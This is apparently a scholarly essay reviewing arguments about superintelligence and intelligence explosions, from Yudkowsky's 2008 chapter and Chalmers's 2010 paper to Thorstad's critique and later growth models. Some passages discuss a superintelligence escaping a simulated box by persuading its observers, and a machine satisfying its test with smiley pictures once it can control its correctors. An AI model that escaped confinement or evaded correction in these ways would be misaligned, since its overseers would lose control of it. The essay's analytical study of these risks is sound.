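One source of false confidence is the habit of imagining human motives in machines. People evolved to predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place, and they do the same with things that are not human. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly professed that God could be in many places at once but retold stories about God as if he were in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group, who heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called "Uncomp" with sensors covering the whole Earth, made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

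Human minds resemble one another because people share nearly all of their complex biological machinery. Two AIs need not share any of it, and Yudkowsky suggests that they might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He concludes that nobody can predict what "AIs" in general will want. The conclusion is sound, but the number of possible minds does not show how likely any of them is. People will build only a few of the possible designs, for their own purposes, and might train a machine on human behaviour until it shared some human habits. His point is a reason not to assume that a machine will be kind, but it does not show that a kind machine would be a rare accident.

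### Intelligence and goals

Yudkowsky also argues that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, when they should think of the gap between humans and other animals. The range from "village idiot" to Einstein is a small dot on a scale that begins with the amoeba. He answers the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that intelligence produced guns. Early humans had no great advantage in teeth or claws, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day drive tanks.

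The comparison with animals leaves out the fact that many people designed the tank, over centuries, using knowledge they had inherited. Steve Fuller had argued in *Futures* that shared knowledge of this sort is what changes history. A machine cleverer than any individual might still be less capable than a society. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also needs the claim that one AI could do the work of many people. The obvious reasons to think so are that an AI could be copied and could work quickly.

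He refines his idea of intelligence with the term "optimization process", meaning a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. If a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know, he can predict where they will end up without being able to predict any of the turns. Similarly, only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car, so anything that reliably produces cars must be steering towards them. The definition does not require consciousness or emotion, and it also covers natural selection, which produces wings and eyes without having a mind.

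A system's ability to reach goals does not determine which goals it has. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion follows only if the superintelligence also has the goal of baking them. He finds the same gap in the claims that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity, or would cure diseases, because it could. This makes the chapter more balanced than its reputation might suggest. Its title calls AI both a positive and a negative factor, because a superintelligence with suitable goals could protect people from the book's other twelve risks.

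Yudkowsky therefore argued that engineers should stop trying to forecast AI in general and choose a design whose good effects they could justify. No theory predicts whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry a 30-ton lorry, so civil engineers choose a structure they understand and add a safety margin. He contrasted them with alchemists, and thought that early AI researchers who expected neural networks to become "intelligent" through training were more like the alchemists. The comparison proved a poor guide to what would work, since trained neural networks became the basis of the most capable AI systems, but it has held up better as a warning. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would accumulate working methods until they had an intelligent machine, without deeply understanding how the whole system worked.

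### The speed of self-improvement

Yudkowsky takes over Good's intelligence explosion and adds an analogy from nuclear physics. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago assembled a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. The important quantity was k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above it. The team reached k = 1.0006. A neutron lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so two minutes contained about 1,200 generations, and

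1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2

The reaction therefore doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons appear about ten seconds late. Yudkowsky calculates that the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second if the pile had been able to sustain itself without these delayed neutrons.

Now let k stand for the number of further improvements that an AI can make as a result of one improvement to itself. If k is 0.9994, a single improvement leads to a total of

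1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) ≈ 1,667

improvements, and then the process stops. If k is 1.0006, the total has no limit. A tiny difference in design could thus separate a slow machine from a runaway one, even though its builders had been making steady progress. Yudkowsky also uses the pile to answer people who point to the slow pace of AI research. Physicists took years to build the first pile, but once it was running, its speed depended on neutrons and not on physicists.

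The analogy shows that sudden growth is possible, but it gives no reason to expect a k above 1. That assumption is the weakest step in the chapter. Fermi could measure k and calculate which layer would bring it to 1, but nobody had measured anything comparable for a mind that redesigns itself. The objections to Good's argument also apply here, since k would fall if improvements became harder to find, and 1,667 trivial improvements might add up to very little.

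Yudkowsky gives other reasons to expect a leap. A promising prototype might attract $100 million of investment, which would buy a thousand times the computing power. Human brains are only three times as large as chimpanzees' brains, with a prefrontal cortex six times as large, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short evolutionary time. But he also writes that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, and all skyscrapers were built late in that period. Much of that progress must therefore have come from accumulated knowledge.

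He also argues that a careful engineer should assume a large jump even without proof of one. If such a jump is possible, people must work out how to make AI safe before it arrives, and no safeguard should depend on the programmers' ability to switch the machine off or rewrite it. This argument is more persuasive than the forecast because it requires only that the risk be worth guarding against.

Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a September blog review of the book of the same name, called Yudkowsky's AI chapter probably the most important in the book but found some of its claims about how fast an AI could improve implausible. The reviewer added that the argument requires only that whoever builds such an AI first gains an important advantage, which depends little on the speed of improvement. Robin Hanson, who wrote the book's chapter on social collapse, disputed the point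 about speed with Yudkowsky at length on *Overcoming Bias* later in 2008. Their exchange fills much of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which Yudkowsky's own institute published.

### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divides possible failures into technical and philosophical ones. In a technical failure, the program does not do what its makers expect. He illustrates this with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and used half of each set for training. The network classified the other half perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. All the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

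He applies this to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 suggested teaching machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, and then making human happiness their basic motive. While such a machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by helping people. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, which would satisfy its test just as well. The machine would have passed every check its makers could run, because the conditions that made it fail would arise only later.

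Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the tank story may be apocryphal, but that such failures are a real problem for people who build neural networks. In another footnote he reports Hibbard's reply that the analogy does not hold for machines that learn from rewards in general. In Hibbard's design, people would keep expressing agreement or disagreement, which would correct the machine's model of happiness. This answers the case of the little pictures as long as people can still correct the machine. It is less convincing for a machine that can control the people who are supposed to correct it, which is the case that concerned Yudkowsky most.

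A more natural objection is that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant. Yudkowsky answers that the program is the machine itself, not a set of instructions for it to interpret, and that the machine will act on its makers' intentions only if they have succeeded in making it care about them. This is among the best passages in the chapter because it distinguishes understanding a wish from being motivated to fulfill it. How easily one can occur without the other in practice depends on how the machine is built, which nobody could test in 2008.

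In a philosophical failure, the machine does what its makers intended, but they wanted the wrong thing. Yudkowsky recalls the idealists who advocated communism in the late nineteenth century and imagines programmers who build an AI to establish it. These programmers value people's happiness and believe that communism will bring it about. That belief is a prediction, which a good AI could correct from experience, just as an AI built before Copernicus could discover that the Earth goes round the Sun. But if the programmers have made communism itself the goal, the AI will keep pursuing it despite evidence that it causes misery. They should have made happiness the goal and left the means open. This advice is sensible, but programmers must still choose which ends to specify, and people disagree about those too.

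### "Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky's solution is "Friendly AI", his aim since the early days of the Singularity Institute. In this chapter the term covers both the knowledge needed to build an AI with chosen motives and the AI itself. Critics often told him such an AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own program and remove any constraint. Yudkowsky replies that being able to change one's motives is no reason to want to. For example, he would not swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die.

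An AI might still change its motives by mistake. To prevent this, he suggests that it could prove each change safe before making it, much as engineers prove that a computer chip's design is correct. Some chips had 155 million transistors, and manufacturers cannot repair them after sale, so engineers choose the main steps of a proof and a program fills in the details. A simpler program then checks the result, which makes a proof with ten billion steps as reliable as one with ten.

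The comparison is useful but leaves out the hardest part, which is specifying what to prove. Engineers can prove a multiplication circuit correct because they can define multiplication exactly. No one had an exact definition of what it means for a machine to be good for humanity, so a proof about Friendly AI had nothing to establish. Yudkowsky offered the idea only as one way an AI's goals might stay stable. He thought the whole problem was more likely soluble than not, but that people would probably not get round to solving it in time.

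### The Oxford conference and its survey

FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from July 17 to 20, 2008, two weeks after the book came out. In an informal survey, the organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers.

| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
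|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
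| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Superintelligent AI tied as the most likely cause of extinction, although participants thought it less likely than most of the other causes to kill a million people. AI was the only risk with the same median probability for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants apparently expected that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. The editors had similarly written in the book that with superintelligence people may be "either completely safe or altogether doomed".

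Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, and if some of those meant zero, the medians are too high. They also name biases that probably affected the answers, including the tendency to give a higher total when a question lists the possible causes separately, and the availability of vivid examples, which Yudkowsky had described in the book. They plot each answer as a dot but do not state how many people took part.

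A larger problem is that the participants were self-selected. People who spend four days discussing global catastrophes are likely to think them more probable than other people do, and some participants had probably helped to shape the subject. The overall figure of 19% is not far below the 25% that Bostrom had treated as a minimum in 2002, though he had set no time limit. This was also not a survey of AI researchers, whom others polled in later years. The results show what this group believed in 2008 and are very weak evidence of the actual risk.

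The list of causes also reflected the organisers' interests. It contained two entries on nanotechnology and none on climate change or asteroids, which participants added under other risks. Participants disagreed about what governments should do about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted no public funding for them, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop them first.

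### What the reviewers made of it

The most useful review for judging the subject's academic standing appeared in *Risk Analysis*, a leading journal in its field. Seth Baum, a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, welcomed the volume as a sign that global catastrophic risk was becoming a field of its own. He gave the AI chapter one sentence, saying that AI is very difficult to assess but might eventually destroy humanity or, if "Friendly", protect it from all the other risks. He was particularly glad that the editors had included "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support, but he did not examine any of the arguments for including AI. He noted that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others but did not say which.

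*Nature* also reviewed the book. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised it with a line from the review that called it "a mine of peer-reviewed information" on great risks and did not mention AI. This is a publicity quotation, but the label "peer-reviewed" was valuable for a chapter that had first circulated on mailing lists.

In *The American Spectator*, a conservative magazine, the law professor Craig Lerner called the essays learned and generally balanced. In the extracts that Treder reprints, Lerner mentions AI alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology as fields that may produce weapons of unimaginable power. Yudkowsky had instead described a machine that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals, without anyone aiming it. Treder complained that Lerner had spent much of the review on his doubts about global warming, leaving less space for the other threats.

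Among these reviewers, only the anonymous blogger took issue with the AI chapter's reasoning. Oxford University Press reprinted the volume in paperback in 2011, according to FHI's listing of the book. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited the AI chapter in their leading AI textbook when they explained that designers should build in friendliness from the start. Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes the passage. PhilArchive, an online archive for philosophers, lists 35 works that cite *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, including Chalmers's 2010 article.

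## A leading philosopher states the argument: Chalmers, 2010

David Chalmers was one of the best-known living philosophers of mind when he took up superintelligence. In 1995 he had named the "hard problem of consciousness", the problem of explaining why brain activity comes with any inner experience. By 2010 he was a professor at the Australian National University. Neither his salary nor his reputation depended on superintelligence, so other philosophers had less reason to suspect him of promoting his own field.

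Chalmers had been interested in such ideas since his student days and first heard the word "singularity" applied to them in 1997. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York led him to think further about them. The Singularity Institute, a private organisation, ran the conference and so had a direct part in bringing its subject to academic philosophers. Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who both worked with the institute, commented on the paper, as did Hofstadter and the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Drew McDermott. Chalmers tried out the material at several universities and at the West Point military academy, and lectured on it at Oxford on May 10, 2010. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the 59-page article that year, and in 2012 he replied to 26 commentaries on it.

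Chalmers wrote that the singularity had not fascinated philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers in the way one might expect. He called this resistance a shame and thought the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might explain it. He acknowledged that others had discussed his main themes many times, especially outside academia, and said he wanted to analyse them philosophically and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. Unusually for an eminent philosopher, he referred readers to a self-published text, the Singularity Institute's book-length web document "Creating Friendly AI", for a much deeper treatment of most of the issues about machine values.

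### Three premises

Good had presented the intelligence explosion in a few sentences. Chalmers turned it into premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He distinguished three levels of machine:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

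The argument then runs as follows:

1. People will create AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research would be a defeater. Chalmers did not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be trivially true. If machines simply lacked the ability to design better ones, the argument would fail.

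Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation that behaves roughly like a person would be AI. He refers to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the technical prospects.

Several well-known philosophers had denied that computers could think, and Chalmers explains why their objections would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Penrose believed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might build a device that uses the same processes, and that the argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, because a machine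 that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Another objection is that a non-physical mind moves the brain in ways that no device could copy. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one.

The emulation argument gives stronger support for the possibility of AI than for its arrival within centuries. Accurately simulating every particle in a brain may be possible in principle but beyond any computer that people will build. Emulating the brain in less detail requires knowing which details matter, a question the roadmap had left open.

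The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck. This is a serious gap, because only intelligent beings can ask how likely evolution was to produce intelligence, and they will always find that it did so on their own planet, however unlikely that was. He also acknowledges that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult.

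The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since people can't easily improve the process to have cleverer children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming are probably extendible, since programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning process. He thinks people will either create AI by an extendible method or use AI to find such a method soon afterwards. An opponent of the premise would have to claim that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that people can build machines as clever as themselves but no cleverer, and Chalmers finds neither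 claim very plausible.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is Good's argument put as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is labeled AI₁ and its creator AI₀. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, it should be able to design a better machine than AI₀ could. It creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. If each machine exceeds its creator by at least a fixed ratio δ, the series must eventually pass any given multiple of human intelligence. Chalmers suggests that AI++ could mean 100 times human intelligence, if that is a reasonable description of superintelligence on the scale used.

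His "most crucial assumption" is the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that δ is 1.1, so that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. Then

1.1⁴⁸ ≈ 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107

and a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail is a series of gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on. In that case

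1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and total growth never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are.

Less extreme cases depend on both the size of the first gain and how quickly later gains shrink.

| First gain | Later gains | Limit on total growth | Generations to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay at 10% | None | 49 |
| 10% | Each is 95% of the one before | About 7 times | Never |
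| 10% | Each is half the one before | About 1.21 times | Never |
| 100% | Each is 95% of the one before | About 13 million times | 8 |

A small decline in the gains can therefore stop an explosion that starts slowly but hardly affects one that starts with a doubling. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only perhaps 100 generations, in one type of machine that people can build.

Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence grows by 10% a generation, its logarithm grows in equal steps, which are a shrinking percentage of a growing total. The thesis would then be true on one scale and false on the other, for the same machines. Chalmers noticed this and required a scale that agrees with ordinary judgements about intelligence. Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, later gave a real example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*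 (2026). Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so, as Ord points out, one could equally say that the programs have improved exponentially.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single property, or that people and machines could share it. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and it rises with G.

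To make this precise, let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. G amplifies itself if people can create systems with more G than they have, and if any increase in G then brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. It follows that

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

which is the same growth as before without any mention of intelligence. The link between G and H can be looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, for instance, and δ is 1.1, the process takes 73 generations.

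This version is harder to dismiss, because a critic who thinks general intelligence is a statistical illusion still has to explain why programming ability would not amplify itself. But an explosion in G matters only if H rises with it, and Chalmers treats that as an open question for each capacity. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise than that happiness would, though a machine might become better at creating happy systems without being happy itself.

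### What could prevent a singularity

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by the part of this argument they affect. Structural obstacles would stop any capacity from amplifying itself. Machines might be near an upper limit of intelligence, people might be unable to create anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these, but answers that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's advantage over an average person, for example, let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers adds that even a limited rise in intelligence could have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

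There might also be correlation obstacles, if programming ability exploded but little else improved with it. Finally, manifestation obstacles would prevent people or machines from using abilities they have. These include disasters and resource shortages, but Chalmers thinks the most likely ones are motivational. Governments might prevent people from building AI+, or AI+ might decide that creating a more intelligent successor is against its own interests.

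When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the risk would not lead the US government to try to prevent AI, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge had made a similar point about competition in 1993. Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ "absent defeaters". This is weaker than it may sound, because he thought defeaters, though not inevitable, were the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen. He gave no probability for a singularity.

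### Values and virtual worlds

Chalmers next asks how people could make a good outcome more likely. He prefers AI based on human brains, through emulation or enhancement, because it would probably share basic human values, along with familiar human faults. For other kinds of AI, the difficulty of shaping their values depends on the method. A programmer might write goals directly into a machine, but a learning system acquires its values during training, where people can influence them only through rewards. Chalmers writes that if a machine values scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence, people cannot expect to survive in the long run.

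Chalmers regards Yudkowsky's proposal of provably friendly AI as an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI+ to be built that way. He also suggests giving early AI systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so people have time to study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next.

The danger depends partly on an old philosophical dispute. David Hume thought that reason does not determine what anyone should ultimately want, so a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, superintelligent machines might be supremely moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. By connecting the danger to this dispute, he gave moral philosophers a reason to care about superintelligence.

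As an external safeguard, people could create AI inside a simulated world and watch it before giving it access to the real one. Chalmers calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" and concludes that it is impossible. Anyone who observes the simulation receives information from it, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could persuade its observers to let it out. To reduce that risk, people would also have to keep information about themselves from getting in. He still recommends virtual worlds for the early stages, when the machines would be less capable. He considers switching off a simulation with conscious inhabitants "a form of genocide", so he suggests slowing it down instead. Chalmers agrees with Vinge, who had dismissed confinement altogether, that it would fail against a superintelligence, but he makes a reasonable case that it could give people more time while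 the machines are weaker.

### Uploading

More than a third of the article is about whether people could join the superintelligent machines by uploading themselves to computers. Chalmers asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time with circuits that work in exactly the same way, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished along the way, either replacing a single neuron would have ended it, or it would have faded while the person kept insisting that everything was normal. Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that an uploaded mind would be conscious.

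Chalmers is less sure whether an uploaded person would be the same person. If a computer runs a copy of Dave while the original is still alive, the copy seems to be someone else, and destroying the original would not obviously change that. But if Dave's brain is replaced gradually, it is hard to say when he would have died. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is probably a form of survival and is unsure about the faster kind. Philosophers were divided over a similar case, in which a machine destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards death.

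The questions about uploading were closer to Chalmers's earlier work than anything else in the article, and he republished this part as *Mind Uploading* in a collection of essays (Chalmers, 2014). These questions also brought the article close to transhumanism. Chalmers discusses freezing brains for later uploading, and jokes that he writes about the singularity partly so that future machines will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

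### His forecasts and the AI of 2026

Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised if there were human-level AI within three decades. He put the probability of it arriving before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He was more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil because he thought AI's main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

By December 2026, AI systems had passed the average person at programming, mathematics and many other intellectual tasks. Ord describes AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially or faster. METR says its current set of tasks, which take people at most 16 hours, cannot measure anything longer.

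Chalmers defined AI by behaviour alone and set the standard at an average human. By that definition, there is a strong case that AI has already arrived, well within the period in which he said its arrival would surprise him. The case is incomplete because AI may still lack some skills that these tasks do not test. Ord's examples are continual learning, creativity and learning from few examples. Chalmers was right to doubt that direct programming would succeed and to treat machine learning as a serious possibility. Machine learning has also proved extendible, which supports his second premise.

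There is less evidence for the third. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a few generations of AI that improve their successors do not show that the improvements will keep accelerating. Each generation might take longer than the last, or cost much more to build and test.

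### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad made that uncertainty the basis of a detailed attack. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect explosive growth afterwards. In an earlier working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, he calls them "undersupported", which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

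Thorstad's best general argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more labour and money into the research. Thorstad attributes this to the problems themselves, because any researcher, human or artificial, makes the easy discoveries first. Even a slight decline has a large effect over many generations. If the first generation gains 10% and each later gain is a twentieth smaller than the one before, growth stops at about seven times the starting level.

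He adds that one slow process can hold up all the others. If engineers eliminate nine tenths of a program's running time but cannot speed up the rest, the program becomes only ten times faster. Hardware also requires mines, factories and energy, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have led at best to linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chess and Go results are in Elo points, and Ord's observation about logarithmic scales applies directly to them. Thorstad also wrote that nobody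 had supplied a plausible measure on which performance rises exponentially. METR's time horizon has since provided one, although Ord warns that it could rise without limit while a machine still lacked important abilities.

Thorstad then argues that Chalmers's example of Turing cannot show that returns will stay high for dozens of generations, because it comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, yet they could not have designed what he did. Chalmers could answer that G may simply be design ability. But then it is no longer obvious that Turing differed only slightly from an average person, and Turing's machines could not design anything at all.

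This criticism succeeds, and since Chalmers offered little other direct support for the proportionality thesis, it leaves the amplification premise without a good argument for it. Thorstad does not show that the premise is false, and he does little to weaken the equivalence and extension premises. Some of his criticism also applies to faster growth than Chalmers's argument needs. Thorstad observes that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, which he considers too slow for the usual idea of an intelligence explosion. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about 13 years, well within the "decades" that Chalmers allowed.

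### Replies to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) replied by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments, faces less compelling objections, and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to affect safety. This position concedes part of Thorstad's case, since he was attacking the strong version. Thorstad has continued to argue against the singularity, including in an interview with Haimes recorded in October 2025, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

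The better answer to diminishing returns comes from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. In a standard model of research that Ord explains, efficiency grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive and makes each new idea harder to find than the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows down, as Thorstad would expect. But if AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the labour is L = C × A, so

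dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate rises by 19% each time efficiency doubles. If β is 1 instead, the growth rate falls by 16%.

Chalmers had mentioned this mechanism only in a footnote, as the "population explosion" of AI researchers that Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. It does not require each machine to be more intelligent than the last, so it can work even where the proportionality thesis fails. For the same reason, it does not establish Chalmers's conclusion. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" because a vast number of human-level researchers are not yet AI++ and would still have to discover how to build it.

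Whether λ is greater than β has to be measured, and the measurements are poor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence is inconclusive. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite an estimate of the ratio of λ to β with a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42. An explosion requires a ratio above 1, so the range includes both outcomes. A reader of their draft doubted that copies of one AI would be worth as much as different people, because the copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an excellent researcher could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. Both points are reasonable and affect how much labour the model should count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) extends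 this kind of model to gains in capability as well as efficiency, and again finds an explosion only if the returns exceed 1.

Chalmers's claim that AI++ would follow "soon after" AI+ also depends on how long each generation takes to create the next. Ord calls this the "generation time" and considers it a neglected factor in models of intelligence explosions. At two years each, 49 generations would take 98 years, and at two months each they would take about eight. Chalmers relied on faster hardware to shorten the generation time, but a new generation may also need long training runs, experiments or new factories. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough and the gains do not add up to a finite limit. He thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Chalmers's argument does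 not need infinite growth, and Ord warns that even a steady tenfold acceleration would produce a decade of progress every year.

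## Twenty-six commentaries and a reply, 2012

The symposium on Chalmers's article grew out of a plenary talk on the singularity that he gave in 2010 at a consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. Uziel Awret recounts in *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers discussed the talk at one of the conference's closing parties and agreed that it would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret became the guest editor and sought commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists and biologists. The journal also accepted submissions, and enough pieces arrived to fill two issues. The first, in early 2012, had thirteen commentaries, and the second had the other thirteen and Chalmers's reply.

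The 26 commentaries have 28 authors. Chalmers counts nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, two writers and a researcher at the Singularity Institute. The other eight come from cultural studies, cybernetics, economics, mathematics, neuroscience, physics, psychiatry and psychology. He also sorts the commentaries by their attitude to the singularity. The table combines his two lists. The piece that a philosopher co-wrote with the Singularity Institute researcher is listed under philosophers.

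| Attitude to the singularity | Philosophers | AI researchers | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedly for | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Leaning that way, or sympathetic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Mildly sceptical | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wholly sceptical | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Chalmers described these figures as approximate, and they add up to 25. He left out the philosopher Richard Brown's commentary on consciousness in simulated worlds. Six of the eight AI researchers were favourable, but they were not a representative sample of their profession. They included Ray Kurzweil, who had already written two popular books on the subject, and Ben Goertzel, whom Awret thanks for advice.

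### Bodies, brains and computation

Chalmers had wanted his opponents to say which premise they rejected, and he called the result a partial success. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, only Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky engaged with his arguments in detail. The other four mostly named something they thought AI would lack.

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, thought that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable than Chalmers supposed, because it would lack a body and a place in the world. In his view, a brain does more than process symbols, and its intelligence can't be separated from the surroundings it deals with. He also suggested that an intelligence explosion would slow down and level off without values, which need a rich environment.

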